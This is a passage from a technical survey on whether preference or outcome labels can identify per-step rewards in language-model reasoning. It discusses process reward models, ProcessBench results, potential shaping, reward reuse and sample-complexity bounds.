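which is low if either accuracy is low. A model that never reports a mistake has $a=0$ and scores 0, although it is right about every correct solution. The weakest-step model of Jia, Fang and colleagues, with 7 billion parameters, recognized 84.6% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the mistake in only 11.3% of the others. Its F1 is 19.9, whereas the ordinary average would be a flattering 48.

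Researchers need a threshold to turn continuous step scores into a verdict, and they usually choose it using human labels. Nikulkov chose both the threshold and the formula for comparing scores before and after a step to maximize F1 on the GSM8K part. Jia, Fang and colleagues used the MATH part to choose thresholds for several competing methods and the temperature $\alpha$ for their own. So even a method trained only on outcomes uses a little information from step labels at this stage.

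A high F1 against error labels supports using a score to detect errors. It supports a claim about the rater's per-step rewards only if separate evidence shows that the rater rewards steps for being correct. In the multiplication example, a grader who cares only about the final answer gives the same local reward to the plan, the slip in step 2, and the correction after it. A reward model that recovered these rewards perfectly would therefore miss the mistake. The advantages under the model's own policy would locate it, since only the slip's advantage is negative. Any score that reacted to false arithmetic would also locate it, whatever the rater thought about arithmetic.

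### Early comparisons of outcome labels and step labels

Before such a benchmark existed, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of label by training models on grade-school mathematics with feedback on either the final answer or every step. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), final performance was similar, but feedback on steps reduced the number of right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

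Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, GPT-4, and the harder MATH problems. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the labels only up to the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on it chose among many sampled solutions to each of 500 test problems and was right 78.2% of the time. This was more accurate than both a reward model trained on final answers and a majority vote.

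That comparison was confounded because the outcome-trained model had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which only the labels differed. For the same solutions, they used step labels from their large reward model, that model's label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The large model's whole-solution labels beat final-answer checks, which accept solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

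In these experiments, success meant choosing a good complete solution. Lightman and colleagues read the outcome-trained model's score only at the last token, so they did not test whether it could locate a mistake. Since then, researchers have tested directly whether models can locate mistakes, and have begun to use methods such as TCRM and IPVRM to train the intermediate scores, which were left untrained in earlier outcome models.

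### How well the models locate mistakes

Nikulkov reports F1 averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench for a range of models. In the table, "Final answers" means the training labels recorded only whether each solution reached the right answer.

| Model | Parameters | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | Steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | Steps | 73.5 |
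| Qwen2.5-Math trained on PRM800K | 7 billion | Steps | 56.5 |
| TCRM, mathematics data | 8 billion | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Implicit PRM | 8 billion | Final answers | 43.2 |
| ABC | 8 billion | Final answers | 24.7 |
| TCRM, preference data | 8 billion | Preferences between responses | 23.7 |

The gap between 78.3 and 44.9 can't be attributed to step labels alone, because the top model has nine times as many parameters as the TCRM model and started from a base specialized in mathematics, while TCRM started from a general Llama model. Size probably explains little of the gap, since the 7-billion-parameter version of the top model still reaches 73.5. Step labels also don't guarantee a good result. Two other models that Nikulkov lists as step-trained, each with 8 billion parameters, average 28.4 and 26.6, well below TCRM.

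The last row matters more than the headline result for the question of what preferences can identify. The TCRM model that scored 44.9 learned from final-answer labels on mathematics problems, not from people's preferences, so its score is not evidence about step scores learned from ordinary preference data. The same method and base model scored 23.7 with the Skywork preference data. The two datasets also differ in subject, so the lower score doesn't prove that preferences are the worse source.

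Nikulkov applied ABC, which divides the final score according to attention weights, to the same trained TCRM model that scored 44.9. Changes in the model's running score located mistakes moderately well, but dividing its final score by attention located them poorly. Because both methods used the same network, neither the training data nor the base model can explain the difference.

Jia, Fang and colleagues also compared their weakest-step method with Implicit PRM on other training data, where both learned from the final answers of the same solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter base, the weakest-step method averaged 40.2 and Implicit PRM 32.5. With a 3-billion-parameter base, the averages were 37.6 and 30.9. The lead was not consistent across difficulty levels, and with the larger base Implicit PRM scored higher on Omni-MATH, by 25.1 to 19.9.

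Gao and colleagues report the largest gain over Implicit PRM. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, IPVRM raised the average from 25.4 to 39.1. With 8 billion parameters, the gain shrank to 3.4 points, from 42.2 to 45.6. These figures come from summing the log-ratios within each step. With the sum from the start of the solution, which Yuan and colleagues use, the small IPVRM model drops to 32.1 and its lead over Implicit PRM falls from 13.7 points to 8.3.

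Gao and colleagues also found that training changes that help a model rank complete solutions can make it worse at locating mistakes. When they gave late prefixes more weight in training, the small model's choices among complete MATH solutions improved from 45.2% correct to 46.5%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving early prefixes more weight had the opposite effect, lowering MATH accuracy to 43.1% and raising the ProcessBench score to 40.1. A developer who chose the weighting only by its results on complete solutions would have made the model worse at finding mistakes.

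A model can also locate mistakes without learning from any labels of this kind. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) started from a general 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They placed a plus or minus sign after each step, used the model's probabilities for these signs to judge where the first mistake was likely to be, and trained a reward model on those judgements. They used no step labels, final answers or preferences. The reward model scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench, an average of about 48, compared with about 37 for the base model judging one solution at a time.

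That average is higher than TCRM's, though the base model is also larger. If a model can learn to find mistakes entirely from its earlier training, a good score after preference training doesn't show that it learned this from the preferences. A fair test would include the same base model without the preference data. Jia, Fang and colleagues list such a baseline for their 7-billion-parameter base model, which averages 19.9 when simply asked to find mistakes. Training on outcomes raised the average to 40.2, but part of that gain may come from drawing out abilities the model already had.

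### Changing the format, the reference model or the seed

A score for a step of reasoning should not change much when the same reasoning has a different layout. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on solutions with tags such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY, then tested them on ProcessBench, where the solutions have another layout. They also used the models to choose among complete solutions in the familiar layout. On this second test, the two 8-billion-parameter models were nearly tied, at 46.7% correct for Implicit PRM and 46.8% for IPVRM. The 0.6-billion-parameter models were 3 points apart on this test and 13.7 points apart on ProcessBench. Gao and colleagues infer that models trained on whole sequences can learn to rely on features of the layout that don't carry over.

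That is plausible, but ProcessBench has both an unfamiliar layout and a different task, since the models have to find a mistake instead of choosing a solution. A model could be poor at finding mistakes in any layout. To separate the two effects, someone would have to write solutions with the same reasoning in both layouts and compare the scores step by step.

Reference models are worth testing in the same way, because changing the reference can reverse which token gets more credit in the small tree. Nikulkov scored Implicit PRM with and without its reference model. Without it, the average F1 fell only from 43.2 to 42.8, but the score on GSM8K fell from 72.1 to 57.7 and the score on Omni-MATH rose from 26.7 to 36.7. The average alone therefore doesn't show how much the reference model matters. Removing the reference model is, however, a cruder change than swapping it for another reasonable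 one.

The effect of random seeds is the least explored. Lightman and colleagues and Gadetsky and colleagues repeated experiments with three seeds, but they compared how often the chosen solutions were right and didn't check whether individual steps kept their scores. Nikulkov reports slightly different figures for the ordinary Llama reward model in two places, apparently from separate training runs. Its accuracy on complete responses was 92.6% both times, but the average squared change in score between neighbouring tokens was 9.18 in one and 7.98 in the other. This hints that token scores vary more between runs than final scores do, but it doesn't show whether the two runs would rank the steps of a given answer differently.

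It would take little work to measure how much the step scores vary between training runs. An analyst could train several reward models that differ only in their seed, score the same responses with each, and correlate the step scores within each response. Low correlations between models that predict preferences equally well would show that the data and the training method don't determine the step scores. High correlations would be harder to interpret, because scores can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a rule that gives all the reward to the last token scores every earlier step zero in every run, even if some of those steps mattered.

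### Weak identification, too little data or a poor model

A bad result on any of these tests may mean that the labels leave the step scores undetermined, that the dataset is too small, or that the model is too weak to recognize a mistake. Most published comparisons change more than one of these factors at a time.

Simulated raters can separate the identification problem from other sources of error. The two worlds from the discussion of checking steps differ only in how they divide each total among the steps, so simulated raters would produce comparisons with the same distribution in both. A method that learns only from those comparisons must return the same step scores for both worlds, apart from chance, and will be wrong about at least one. A larger dataset or network wouldn't change this.

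With real raters, an analyst can train models with several seeds on growing amounts of data. If their step scores converge, too little data was at least part of the problem. If accuracy on complete responses levels off while the step scores go on disagreeing, more comparisons of the same kind are unlikely to help. (These two designs are original suggestions.)

Jia, Fang and colleagues saw something close to the second pattern within a single training run. When they scored each solution by its worst prefix alone, F1 on MATH first rose and then collapsed as training continued. The labels and the base model stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain the collapse. The training objective didn't keep the intermediate scores stable.

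They also trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model twice on 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of which contained a mistake. One version learned from the step labels, and the other learned only whether each solution contained a mistake. The version without step labels averaged 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to the other. In a similar experiment on questions from 14 subjects, including law and physics, the F1 was 46.0 without step labels and 49.5 with them. So one label per solution can work nearly as well as step labels when the weakest-step rule holds. The rule held here because the researchers derived each solution's label from human judgements of its steps, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for comparisons between responses.

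They used the same setup to measure the damage from lucky answers. When they replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct", the average fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. So lucky answers alone probably don't explain the much lower average of 40.2 in their main experiment, which also used a different base model and different solutions.

Even when every step has a label, the method of labelling can greatly affect how well a model judges steps. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) labelled the steps of the same 80,000 solutions by two automatic rules and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The first rule used the success rate of sampled continuations. The second measured how much a step raised a language model's probability of the right answer compared with wrong ones. On PRMBench,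 another test of step-level judgement, the model scored 38.8 with the first set of labels and 58.8 with the second, so a low score may be due to the labels rather than the model.

The base model matters too. Implicit PRM scored 25.4 with 0.6 billion parameters and 42.2 with 8 billion, which suggests that much of its trouble at the smaller size came from the weak model and not just from the vagueness of outcome labels. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since each reward model learned from solutions by a model of its own size. A larger model may also score higher even if the labels determine no more about the steps, because it makes better guesses about what a mistake looks like.

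## Decide whether the ambiguity matters for the intended use

Step scores can fail every test against independent evidence and still be good enough for their intended use. A developer who only wants a model to write better complete answers may not care how a reward model divides each answer's total score among its steps, but the division matters to a teacher who wants to show a student where a solution went wrong.

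Skalse and colleagues turn this difference into a test. Let $f$ be a function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce, such as the preference probabilities for every pair of complete answers. Let $g$ be a function that takes a reward function and returns the result someone wants from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

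$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

Every reward function that fits the data then gives the same result, so it makes no difference which one the learner finds.

The tree with four answers, where aa, ab, ba and bb have totals of 2, 0, 1 and 1, shows how the verdict depends on the use. The table applies the test to the four earlier solutions, which all fit the raters' percentages exactly. (This and the other worked examples below are original, except where the text names a source.)

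| Use | All reward on the last token | First token earns the best total still possible | First token earns the worst total still possible | Advantages for a coin-flipping policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best complete answer | aa | aa | aa | aa |
| Choose a first token by its score | tie | a | b | tie |
| Name the token of aa that earned more | second | first | second | second |

The ambiguity is harmless for the first use and harmful for the other two.

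### Training a model for the same task

Potential shaping changes the total reward of every sequence for a given prompt by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies, not only which one is best. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the ranking may be prudent, because practical training algorithms often don't reach the best policy.

Someone who needs only the optimal policy can tolerate much more ambiguity. It is harmless exactly when the same actions stay optimal in every state. For example, lowering the total of ab from 0 to −50 would change the raters' choices but leave aa the best answer.

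RLHF usually adds a penalty for departing from the original model, so the sizes of the gaps between totals matter. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{G(\tau)/\beta}$. Shaping is still harmless, because it adds the same constant to every total for a prompt, and the constant cancels out. But if the original model gives both tokens equal probability at each step and $\beta=1$, the trained model should write aa 53% of the time when its total is 2 and 99.97% of the time when its total is 10. Raters who never err would make the same choices in both cases, so their comparisons determine the best answer but not the model that RLHF should produce.

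Shaping also stops being harmless if training discounts later rewards but the shaping was computed without a discount. In the small tree, setting $p=-2$ and $q=k=0$ gives the tokens of aa rewards of −2 and 4, and the tokens of ba rewards of 0 and 1. If training counts the second token's reward at half its value, aa scores 0 and ba scores 0.5, so the model learns to write ba, the wrong answer. If all the reward were on the last token, aa would still score higher under the same discount, 1 to 0.5.

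### Guiding a model while it writes

ARGS uses a reward model to steer a language model without changing the language model itself. It adds the reward model's score for the text so far to the log-probability of each candidate token. Its output therefore depends on scores for unfinished answers, which shaping can change arbitrarily.

Rashid and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every token but the last earns 0. The reward model still fits the comparisons, but it guides only the last token. In a 300-token answer, the language model would choose the first 299 tokens as it would without guidance.

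In the small tree, suppose the unguided model chooses each token with equal probability, so its answers have an average total of 1. Sampling with the reward model's score added at full weight raises the average to 1.38 if all the reward is on the last token, 1.56 if the reward for each first token is the best total still possible after it, and 1.20 if it is the worst. Guidance that always takes the highest-scoring token does worse in the third case than in the other two, because it starts with b and so cannot produce aa.

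To address this, Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on unfinished responses as well as complete ones. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length and assume that the preferred response has the better prefix. They acknowledge that people find it hard to compare unfinished texts and that most datasets contain no such judgements. But they prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores converges to the log-odds that a response with the first prefix is preferred to one with the second.

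Like TCRM's scores, this quantity depends on how the responses in the dataset continue. That is reasonable for guidance if the language model continues its answers much as the dataset's responses do. Even then, the resulting token probabilities don't match those of any single model trained by RLHF. Calculating the matching probabilities exactly would require summing over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

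Rashid and colleagues compared the approaches on 100 prompts per task, using a separate reward model to score the finished responses. The table shows average scores, with standard errors of about 0.2 for summaries of Reddit posts and 0.1 for responses to the general instructions in UltraFeedback.

| Method | Summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Reward model trained on complete responses (ARGS) | 1.57 | 0.01 |
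| Reward model trained on prefixes, most likely token | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| Reward model trained on prefixes, sampled token | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best of ten complete responses | 2.2 | 1.15 |

ARGS always takes the highest-scoring token, so the third row is the fair comparison. Training on prefixes helped, although for summaries it also involved an extra epoch. The amount of prefix data also mattered. On summaries, the sampled version scored only 1.64, about the same as ARGS, when trained on as many prefix examples as complete ones, and 2.32 when trained on 1.5 times as many.

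The reward model in this experiment clearly helped with summaries, raising the average from −0.11 to 1.57, even though the theorem allows a reward model that gives no guidance until the last token. But in English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, while the version trained on prefixes raised it to 33.2. The translation differences are hard to interpret because the standard errors were about 3.5. All the language models in the study were small by current standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

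Choosing the best of ten complete responses (the last row of the table) avoids the problem because it uses only their total rewards, which the comparisons determine up to a constant. This method beat every form of guidance on UltraFeedback by a wide margin and also did better on Anthropic's dialogues. But it takes more computation. Writing ten responses adds nine times the computation of writing one, whereas guidance added 4.3 times that amount for the summaries and about half that amount for the dialogues, where the reward model was much smaller than the language model.

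### Explaining a response to a person

The ambiguity matters when per-step rewards are used to explain which steps earned or lost credit, because the explanation consists of how the total is divided among the steps. For example, two graders might always agree on a solution's total score, but one deducts a point where an error first appears and the other deducts it at the final line. Comparisons of complete solutions can't distinguish the two graders, but they would give different answers to a student who asks where they lost the point.

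Other explanations pass the test. In the small tree, a developer can tell a user that replacing the last token of aa with b would lower the total by 2, because this is true under every compatible reward function. The developer can also say that, if the second token is chosen by a coin flip, starting with a is worth no more than starting with b. Both statements specify the alternative, and the second also specifies how the answer continues.

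An engineer may instead want to explain the reward model itself, for example to find out why it gave a harmless answer a low score. The model's score for each prefix is then a fact about the model, whatever the raters' rewards were. But an ordinary reward model doesn't compute its final score from its prefix scores, so a drop in those scores may not have caused the low final score. Editing the passage where the scores drop and rescoring the complete answer is a more direct check.

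### Reusing the rewards in a changed environment

Developers often learn a reward in one setting and use it in another, such as when they train a robot in simulation. Suppose an AI agent can search the web, and in training half its searches return a useful page. One reward function gives a search 1 for a useful page and −1 for a useless one. Another gives −3 for a useful page and 3 for a useless one. The average reward of searching is 0 under both, so the agent would make the same decisions in training. But if 90% of searches return a useful page after deployment, the average becomes 0.8 under the first function, which encourages searching, and −2.4 under the second, which discourages it.

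Skalse and colleagues call such a change $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ is the next state. It changes the rewards for an action's possible results but preserves their average under the training environment's probabilities. Their Theorem 4.2 covers any reward function, any two environments and any target average rewards for the actions. It shows that some redistribution preserves every action's average reward in the first environment and, in the second, gives the target average to every action whose results have different probabilities there. For example, rewards of 6.25 for a useful page and −6.25 for a useless one give searching an average of 5 after deployment, since $0.9\times6.25-0.1\times6.25=5$.

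A learner who knows only the $Q$-values, or anything calculated from them, can't rule out any of these functions. An optimal agent's behaviour can be calculated from the $Q$-values, so expert demonstrations can't rule any out either. Comparisons of complete sequences reveal more when outcomes are random. If one run returns a useful page and another a useless one, a rater will prefer the first when the rewards for those pages are 1 and −1, and the second when they are −3 and 3.

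In ordinary text generation, the token a model chooses always appears next, so each choice has only one possible result. Redistributing reward therefore affects only results that never occur in training, and comparisons also leave the rewards for those results undetermined. For example, if a calculator that always worked in training starts returning error messages, the raters' choices contain no information about how to score those messages.

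Theorem 4.2 relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, and the theorem places no limit on reuse. Reuse can still be unsafe, because a change in where sequences end can make potential shaping harmful. Suppose the developer of the small tree reduces the limit from two tokens to one. The possible answers are now a, with a reward of $p+k$, and b, with a reward of $q+k$. Comparisons of two-token answers left $p$ and $q$ free, so the developer cannot tell from those comparisons which one-token answer is better. A developer who shortens a model's reasoning and scores whatever it has written so far faces the same problem.

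### Learning a good policy from totals

The test assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a developer also needs to know how many sequences it takes to find a good policy without seeing step rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the total reward for each sequence is enough, though it takes moderately more sequences than step rewards would.

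Their learner has $n$ sequences of $H$ steps, with the exact total of each. It considers a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, which must include the true one, and picks the function whose step rewards add up most nearly to the observed totals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total of policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected total under the learned rewards. If all totals lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every policy satisfies

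$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Four times as many sequences halve the bound. Doubling the length of the sequences requires eight times as many of them for the same accuracy, if $C(\pi)$ stays the same. The cost thus grows as a power of the length (polynomially), which is far slower than exponential growth.

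$C(\pi)$ measures state-action coverage. For each action in each state, we divide how often $\pi$ takes it by how often the policy that produced the data took it, and $C(\pi)$ is the largest of these ratios. Sequence coverage is the corresponding ratio for complete sequences, which can be much larger. Suppose a task has 20 yes-or-no choices, the state records only how many choices the agent has made, and the policy that produced the data made each choice by tossing a fair coin. A policy that always chooses yes has a state-action ratio of 2 but a sequence ratio of $2^{20}$, or about a million.

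State-action coverage is enough because sequences that pass through the same state share information. Suppose two opening steps, x and y, lead to the same intermediate result, which either of two closing steps, u and v, can follow. Then

$$G(yv)=G(xv)+G(yu)-G(xu),$$

so the learner can work out the total of yv without ever having seen it.

The guarantee covers policy values but not step rewards. If the learned function gives both opening steps 5 too much and both closing steps 5 too little, all the totals are right, and so is the value of every policy, but every step reward is wrong by 5. Jia and colleagues note that large errors can cancel in this way. They prove that this does little harm, because the errors on all routes into a frequently visited state must be nearly equal, as must the errors on all routes out of it. Otherwise some of the observed totals wouldn't fit. In effect, the learned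 rewards differ from the true ones by potential shaping plus small errors.

The result extends to preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. If totals lie between 0 and $V$, the bound on the error in the difference between two policies gains a factor of $Ve^{2V}$. Increasing $V$ from 1 to 3 makes this factor about 160 times larger. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential to the Bradley-Terry model. When one answer is far better than another, raters almost always agree, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

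The advantage of any policy can also replace the unknown step rewards, as an earlier section explained. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step example that uses a bad policy. The first choice earns nothing and leads left or right. On the left, the second choice earns 1 or 0, and on the right it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The bad policy goes left and takes the worse second choice, so its total is 0. The table covers the case where the agent being trained takes the better second choice on either side.

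| First choice | True total | Sum of the bad policy's $Q$-values | Sum of the bad policy's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of $Q$-values goes right and loses 1/3, while one that maximizes the sum of advantages goes left. The advantage of the step to the right is 1/2 and that of the step to the left is 0, although going left is better. The advantages are still a sound training signal, because the second step's advantage makes the total higher for going left.

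### Why text benefits less

Text generation rarely has the shared states that this guarantee requires. When the state is the whole prefix, the last prefix plus the last token is the complete sequence, so the state-action ratio for the final step is the ratio for the complete sequence, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. In the small tree, the formula for the unseen sequence would give bb a total of $1+0-2=-1$, but its true total is 1. The formula fails because the prefixes a and b are different states, so the same second token can be worth more after one than after the other.

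Even a slight difference between the new policy and the old one can have a large effect on the bound. Suppose the new policy writes a particular 100-token answer with each token 10% more likely than under the policy that produced the data. The coverage ratio is then at least $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, and for 300 tokens it is at least 2.6 trillion. The number of sequences that the bound requires grows in proportion to this ratio.

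Learning from totals may still work for text. The bound describes the worst case over all reward functions in $\mathcal{R}$, while a language model's earlier training may already favour plausible ones. Treating different prefixes as the same state, as return decomposition can, would also improve coverage, but only if the differences between those prefixes don't affect later rewards.

### When every step has to be right

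Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much data a learner needs when it sees only totals. Each step reward ranges from 0 to 1, so the total over $H$ steps ranges from 0 to $H$. To find a policy whose expected total is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, a learner needs about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ sequences when state-action coverage is good. Their algorithm achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Earlier work had shown that a learner that sees every step reward needs at least about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ sequences. Doubling the sequence length therefore multiplies the number of sequences needed with totals by 16, and the lower bound with step rewards by 8.

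The worst case behind this result has a single state at each stage, two actions and deterministic transitions, so the extra difficulty comes from compressing $H$ rewards into one number, not from exploring a complicated environment. Ren and Xie obtain the same dependence on length and coverage for Bradley-Terry preferences, apart from factors that depend on the preference model.

By contrast, when a sequence succeeds only if all its steps are right, Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ sequences, even if the data contain every correct step about half the time. The problem is like opening a combination lock. If each of 20 stages has one right action out of two and the data come from random guesses, only about one sequence in a million succeeds, and the failures give almost no information about which actions were wrong. Their bound implies that getting within 1/8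 of the best success rate can take more than 262,000 sequences for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40.

Jia, Fang and colleagues use the same rule in their weakest-step method and prove that, under certain conditions, it identifies step labels given unlimited data. The two results are compatible because identifying the labels may still require an impractical number of examples. Real reasoning is also easier than a combination lock in some respects. The same kinds of error recur across many problems, and successes are less rare because a capable model solves many problems outright.

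Ren and Xie also give a condition under which learning remains practical for rules other than the sum. The condition uses a coefficient that compares the difference between two sets of step rewards with the difference between the outcomes they produce. If very different step rewards give almost the same outcomes, the coefficient is large and the guarantee is weak. For sums, potential shaping can make the coefficient infinite, since it changes the step rewards without changing the totals. But the $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ guarantee for sums doesn't use this coefficient, because finding a good policy doesn't require recovering the step rewards.

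### Tracing an outcome to an early step

A developer who wants to know whether an early step was a mistake needs more than a good policy. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether step $t$ of a process was sound, when we observe only whether the whole process succeeds. The analysis covers factories as well as AI reasoning.

Later steps weaken the evidence about earlier ones. Suppose a solution is either sound or flawed, and each later step has a 5% chance of repairing a flawed solution or spoiling a sound one. The difference in the probability of being sound between initially sound and initially flawed solutions falls from 100 percentage points to 90 after one step, and to about half a point after 50.

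Emadi measures how distinguishable two possibilities are by the chi-squared divergence, which depends on squared differences in probability. Let $\Delta^2$ be this divergence immediately after step $t$, and suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta<1$ of it. In the example $\eta$ is $0.9^2=0.81$. A test whose two error rates add up to at most $\epsilon$ then needs

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

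outcomes, as long as $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps after $t$.

With $\eta=0.9$, $\Delta^2=0.1$ and a million outcomes, no test can reliably judge a step that comes more than about 110 steps before the end. Doubling the number of outcomes extends this critical horizon by only 6.6 steps. If $\eta$ is 0.7 instead, the horizon falls to about 32 steps. Intermediate checks would shorten the distance between a step and the evidence used to judge it.

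This seems to contradict Jia and colleagues' finding that learning from totals takes only polynomially more data than learning from step rewards. Emadi explains that that result assumes limited coverage ratios, whereas the ratios in *The Critical Horizon* grow exponentially with length. This is a good explanation for raw text, where the state is the whole prefix, but it can't be the full one. In the example with sound and flawed solutions, the data could include both states and both kinds of step equally often. The coverage ratio would then stay small, but the evidence about early steps would still fade.

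The two results also address different questions. Jia and colleagues guarantee a policy's expected total reward, while Emadi's bound concerns detecting the effect of one step. If a flaw 50 steps before the end changes the probability of success by only half a percentage point, detecting it requires observing many outcomes, but overlooking it lowers a policy's probability of success by at most that much. The ambiguity may therefore be harmless to a developer training a policy but still prevent an engineer from finding the flawed step.

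Emadi's bound applies to tests that use only final outcomes, and it assumes that success depends only on the state the process ends in. A model that already recognizes bad arithmetic can find an early mistake by reading the step that contains it. Human raters also read the whole solution. In the multiplication example, a rater may deduct a point for writing 398 even though the final answer is correct, and the total drops by that full point no matter how many steps follow.

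## Collect data that would identify the step rewards

A rater who deducts a point for writing 398 knows which step lost the point, but a comparison of whole solutions doesn't record the step. A developer who needs that information has to collect other data, and the table compares five kinds. The calculations that follow are original, except where the text names a source.

| Data | What it identifies | What it still assumes | Cost |
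|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of fragments | Local rewards | Raters count only what is inside the fragment | One judgement each, often a hard one |
| Complete answers that share a prefix | The difference between the two continuations | The Bradley-Terry model | One judgement each |
| Complete answers that differ by one edited step | The edit's effect on the total | For a local reward, later rewards that don't depend on the edit | One judgement each, plus writing the edit |
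| Direct step labels | Whatever the labellers mark, such as correctness | The labellers apply the intended standard | One judgement per step |
| Repeated continuations from a prefix | Prefix values and advantages for a stated policy | A restored state and a reliable way to score the endings | Mostly computation |

Shared-prefix pairs and one-step edits are still comparisons of complete answers, so they can't remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. They only focus a limited number of judgements on the difference being studied.

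### Comparisons of fragments

Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of all fragments determine every step's reward. In the tree with four answers, comparisons of complete answers leave $p$, $q$ and $k$ free, and only three fragment comparisons, also with unlimited data, are needed to fix them. Comparing the answer aa with its first token gives the reward of the second token, $2-p$, which fixes $p$. Comparing ba with b fixes $q$ in the same way. Comparing the first token of aa with its second, each taken alone, gives $(p+k)-(2-p)$, which fixes $k$ once $p$ is known.

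Identifying the step rewards generally takes at least one extra comparison for each unfinished prefix, because each comparison supplies one equation. Raters also have to repeat each comparison many times, since estimating its log-odds to within 0.2 takes about 400 judgements even when opinion is evenly split. Nobody can collect this much data for every prefix of a language model, so a practical method must also assume that similar prefixes have similar rewards.

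Raters may find it hard to judge a fragment at all. "The product is 398" means little without the question, and a rater who sees the question may judge by regret, which yields advantages instead of local rewards. Checking that the fragment scores add up to the right totals would not reveal the problem. In the small tree, the optimal advantages are 0 and 0 for the tokens of aa and −1 and 0 for those of ba, so their sums differ by 1, as the true totals do.

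### Pairs that share a prefix or differ by one step

Comparing two complete answers that share a prefix identifies only the difference between their continuations' total rewards. Suppose one solution to the multiplication problem contains 398, then a correction, and ends with 417, while another contains 408 and ends with 417. If the first solution's total is lower by 0.2, the comparison can't show whether the rater deducted 0.2 for the slip or for the time spent correcting it.

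A one-step edit keeps the later text as well. Replacing step $a_t$ with $a'_t$ changes the total by

$$\big[r(s_t,a'_t)-r(s_t,a_t)\big]+\sum_{u>t}\big[r(s'_u,a_u)-r(s_u,a_u)\big],$$

where $s'_u$ is the later prefix with the edit in it. The bracket on the left is the local contrast, and the sum is the edit's interaction with the text that follows. Suppose the rater deducts 0.2 for the slip, nothing for a useful correction and 0.5 for "correcting" a product that was already right. Changing 398 to 408 and leaving step 3 in place removes the first deduction but adds the last, so the total falls by 0.3 although the edit fixed a mistake.

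The edit isolates a local reward only if the sum is zero. Comparisons can refute that assumption but can't confirm it. In the small tree, changing the first token from b to a raises the total by 1 if the second token is a and lowers it by 1 if the second token is b, so later rewards must depend on the first token. If the two effects had been equal, changing the first token could still have shifted later rewards by the same amount for both endings.

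Developers can also let the system continue freely after an edit, which measures the edit's whole downstream effect. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for agents that search for documents. It deletes one of the ten documents retrieved at some step, keeps the logged history up to that point and replays the search from there. It attributes any later difference to the missing document, which is justified only if the replay has no randomness or the results are averaged over enough replays with and without the document.

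### Restoring the state before trying another action

According to Zhang, such a replay identifies a causal contrast if the experimenter restores everything before the step that affected the outcome, then runs both the original action and a reference action drawn from a declared distribution. Both actions must be possible in the restored state, and both branches must follow the same downstream protocol. The average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the contrast. Using the same random numbers in both branches may make the estimate more precise but doesn't change what it estimates.

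His second proposition shows what can go wrong when the records contain only text. A hidden variable $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the text history is always the same, the action equals $Z$, and the outcome is always a success. For example, an agent might send a request to server 1 when a hidden flag is 1 and to server 0 when it is 0, while the log records the server and the success but not the flag.

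| Hidden flag | Logged choice and result | Unused server in world 1 | Unused server in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server 1, success | Server 0 would fail | Server 0 would succeed |
| 0 | Server 0, success | Server 1 would succeed | Server 1 would fail |

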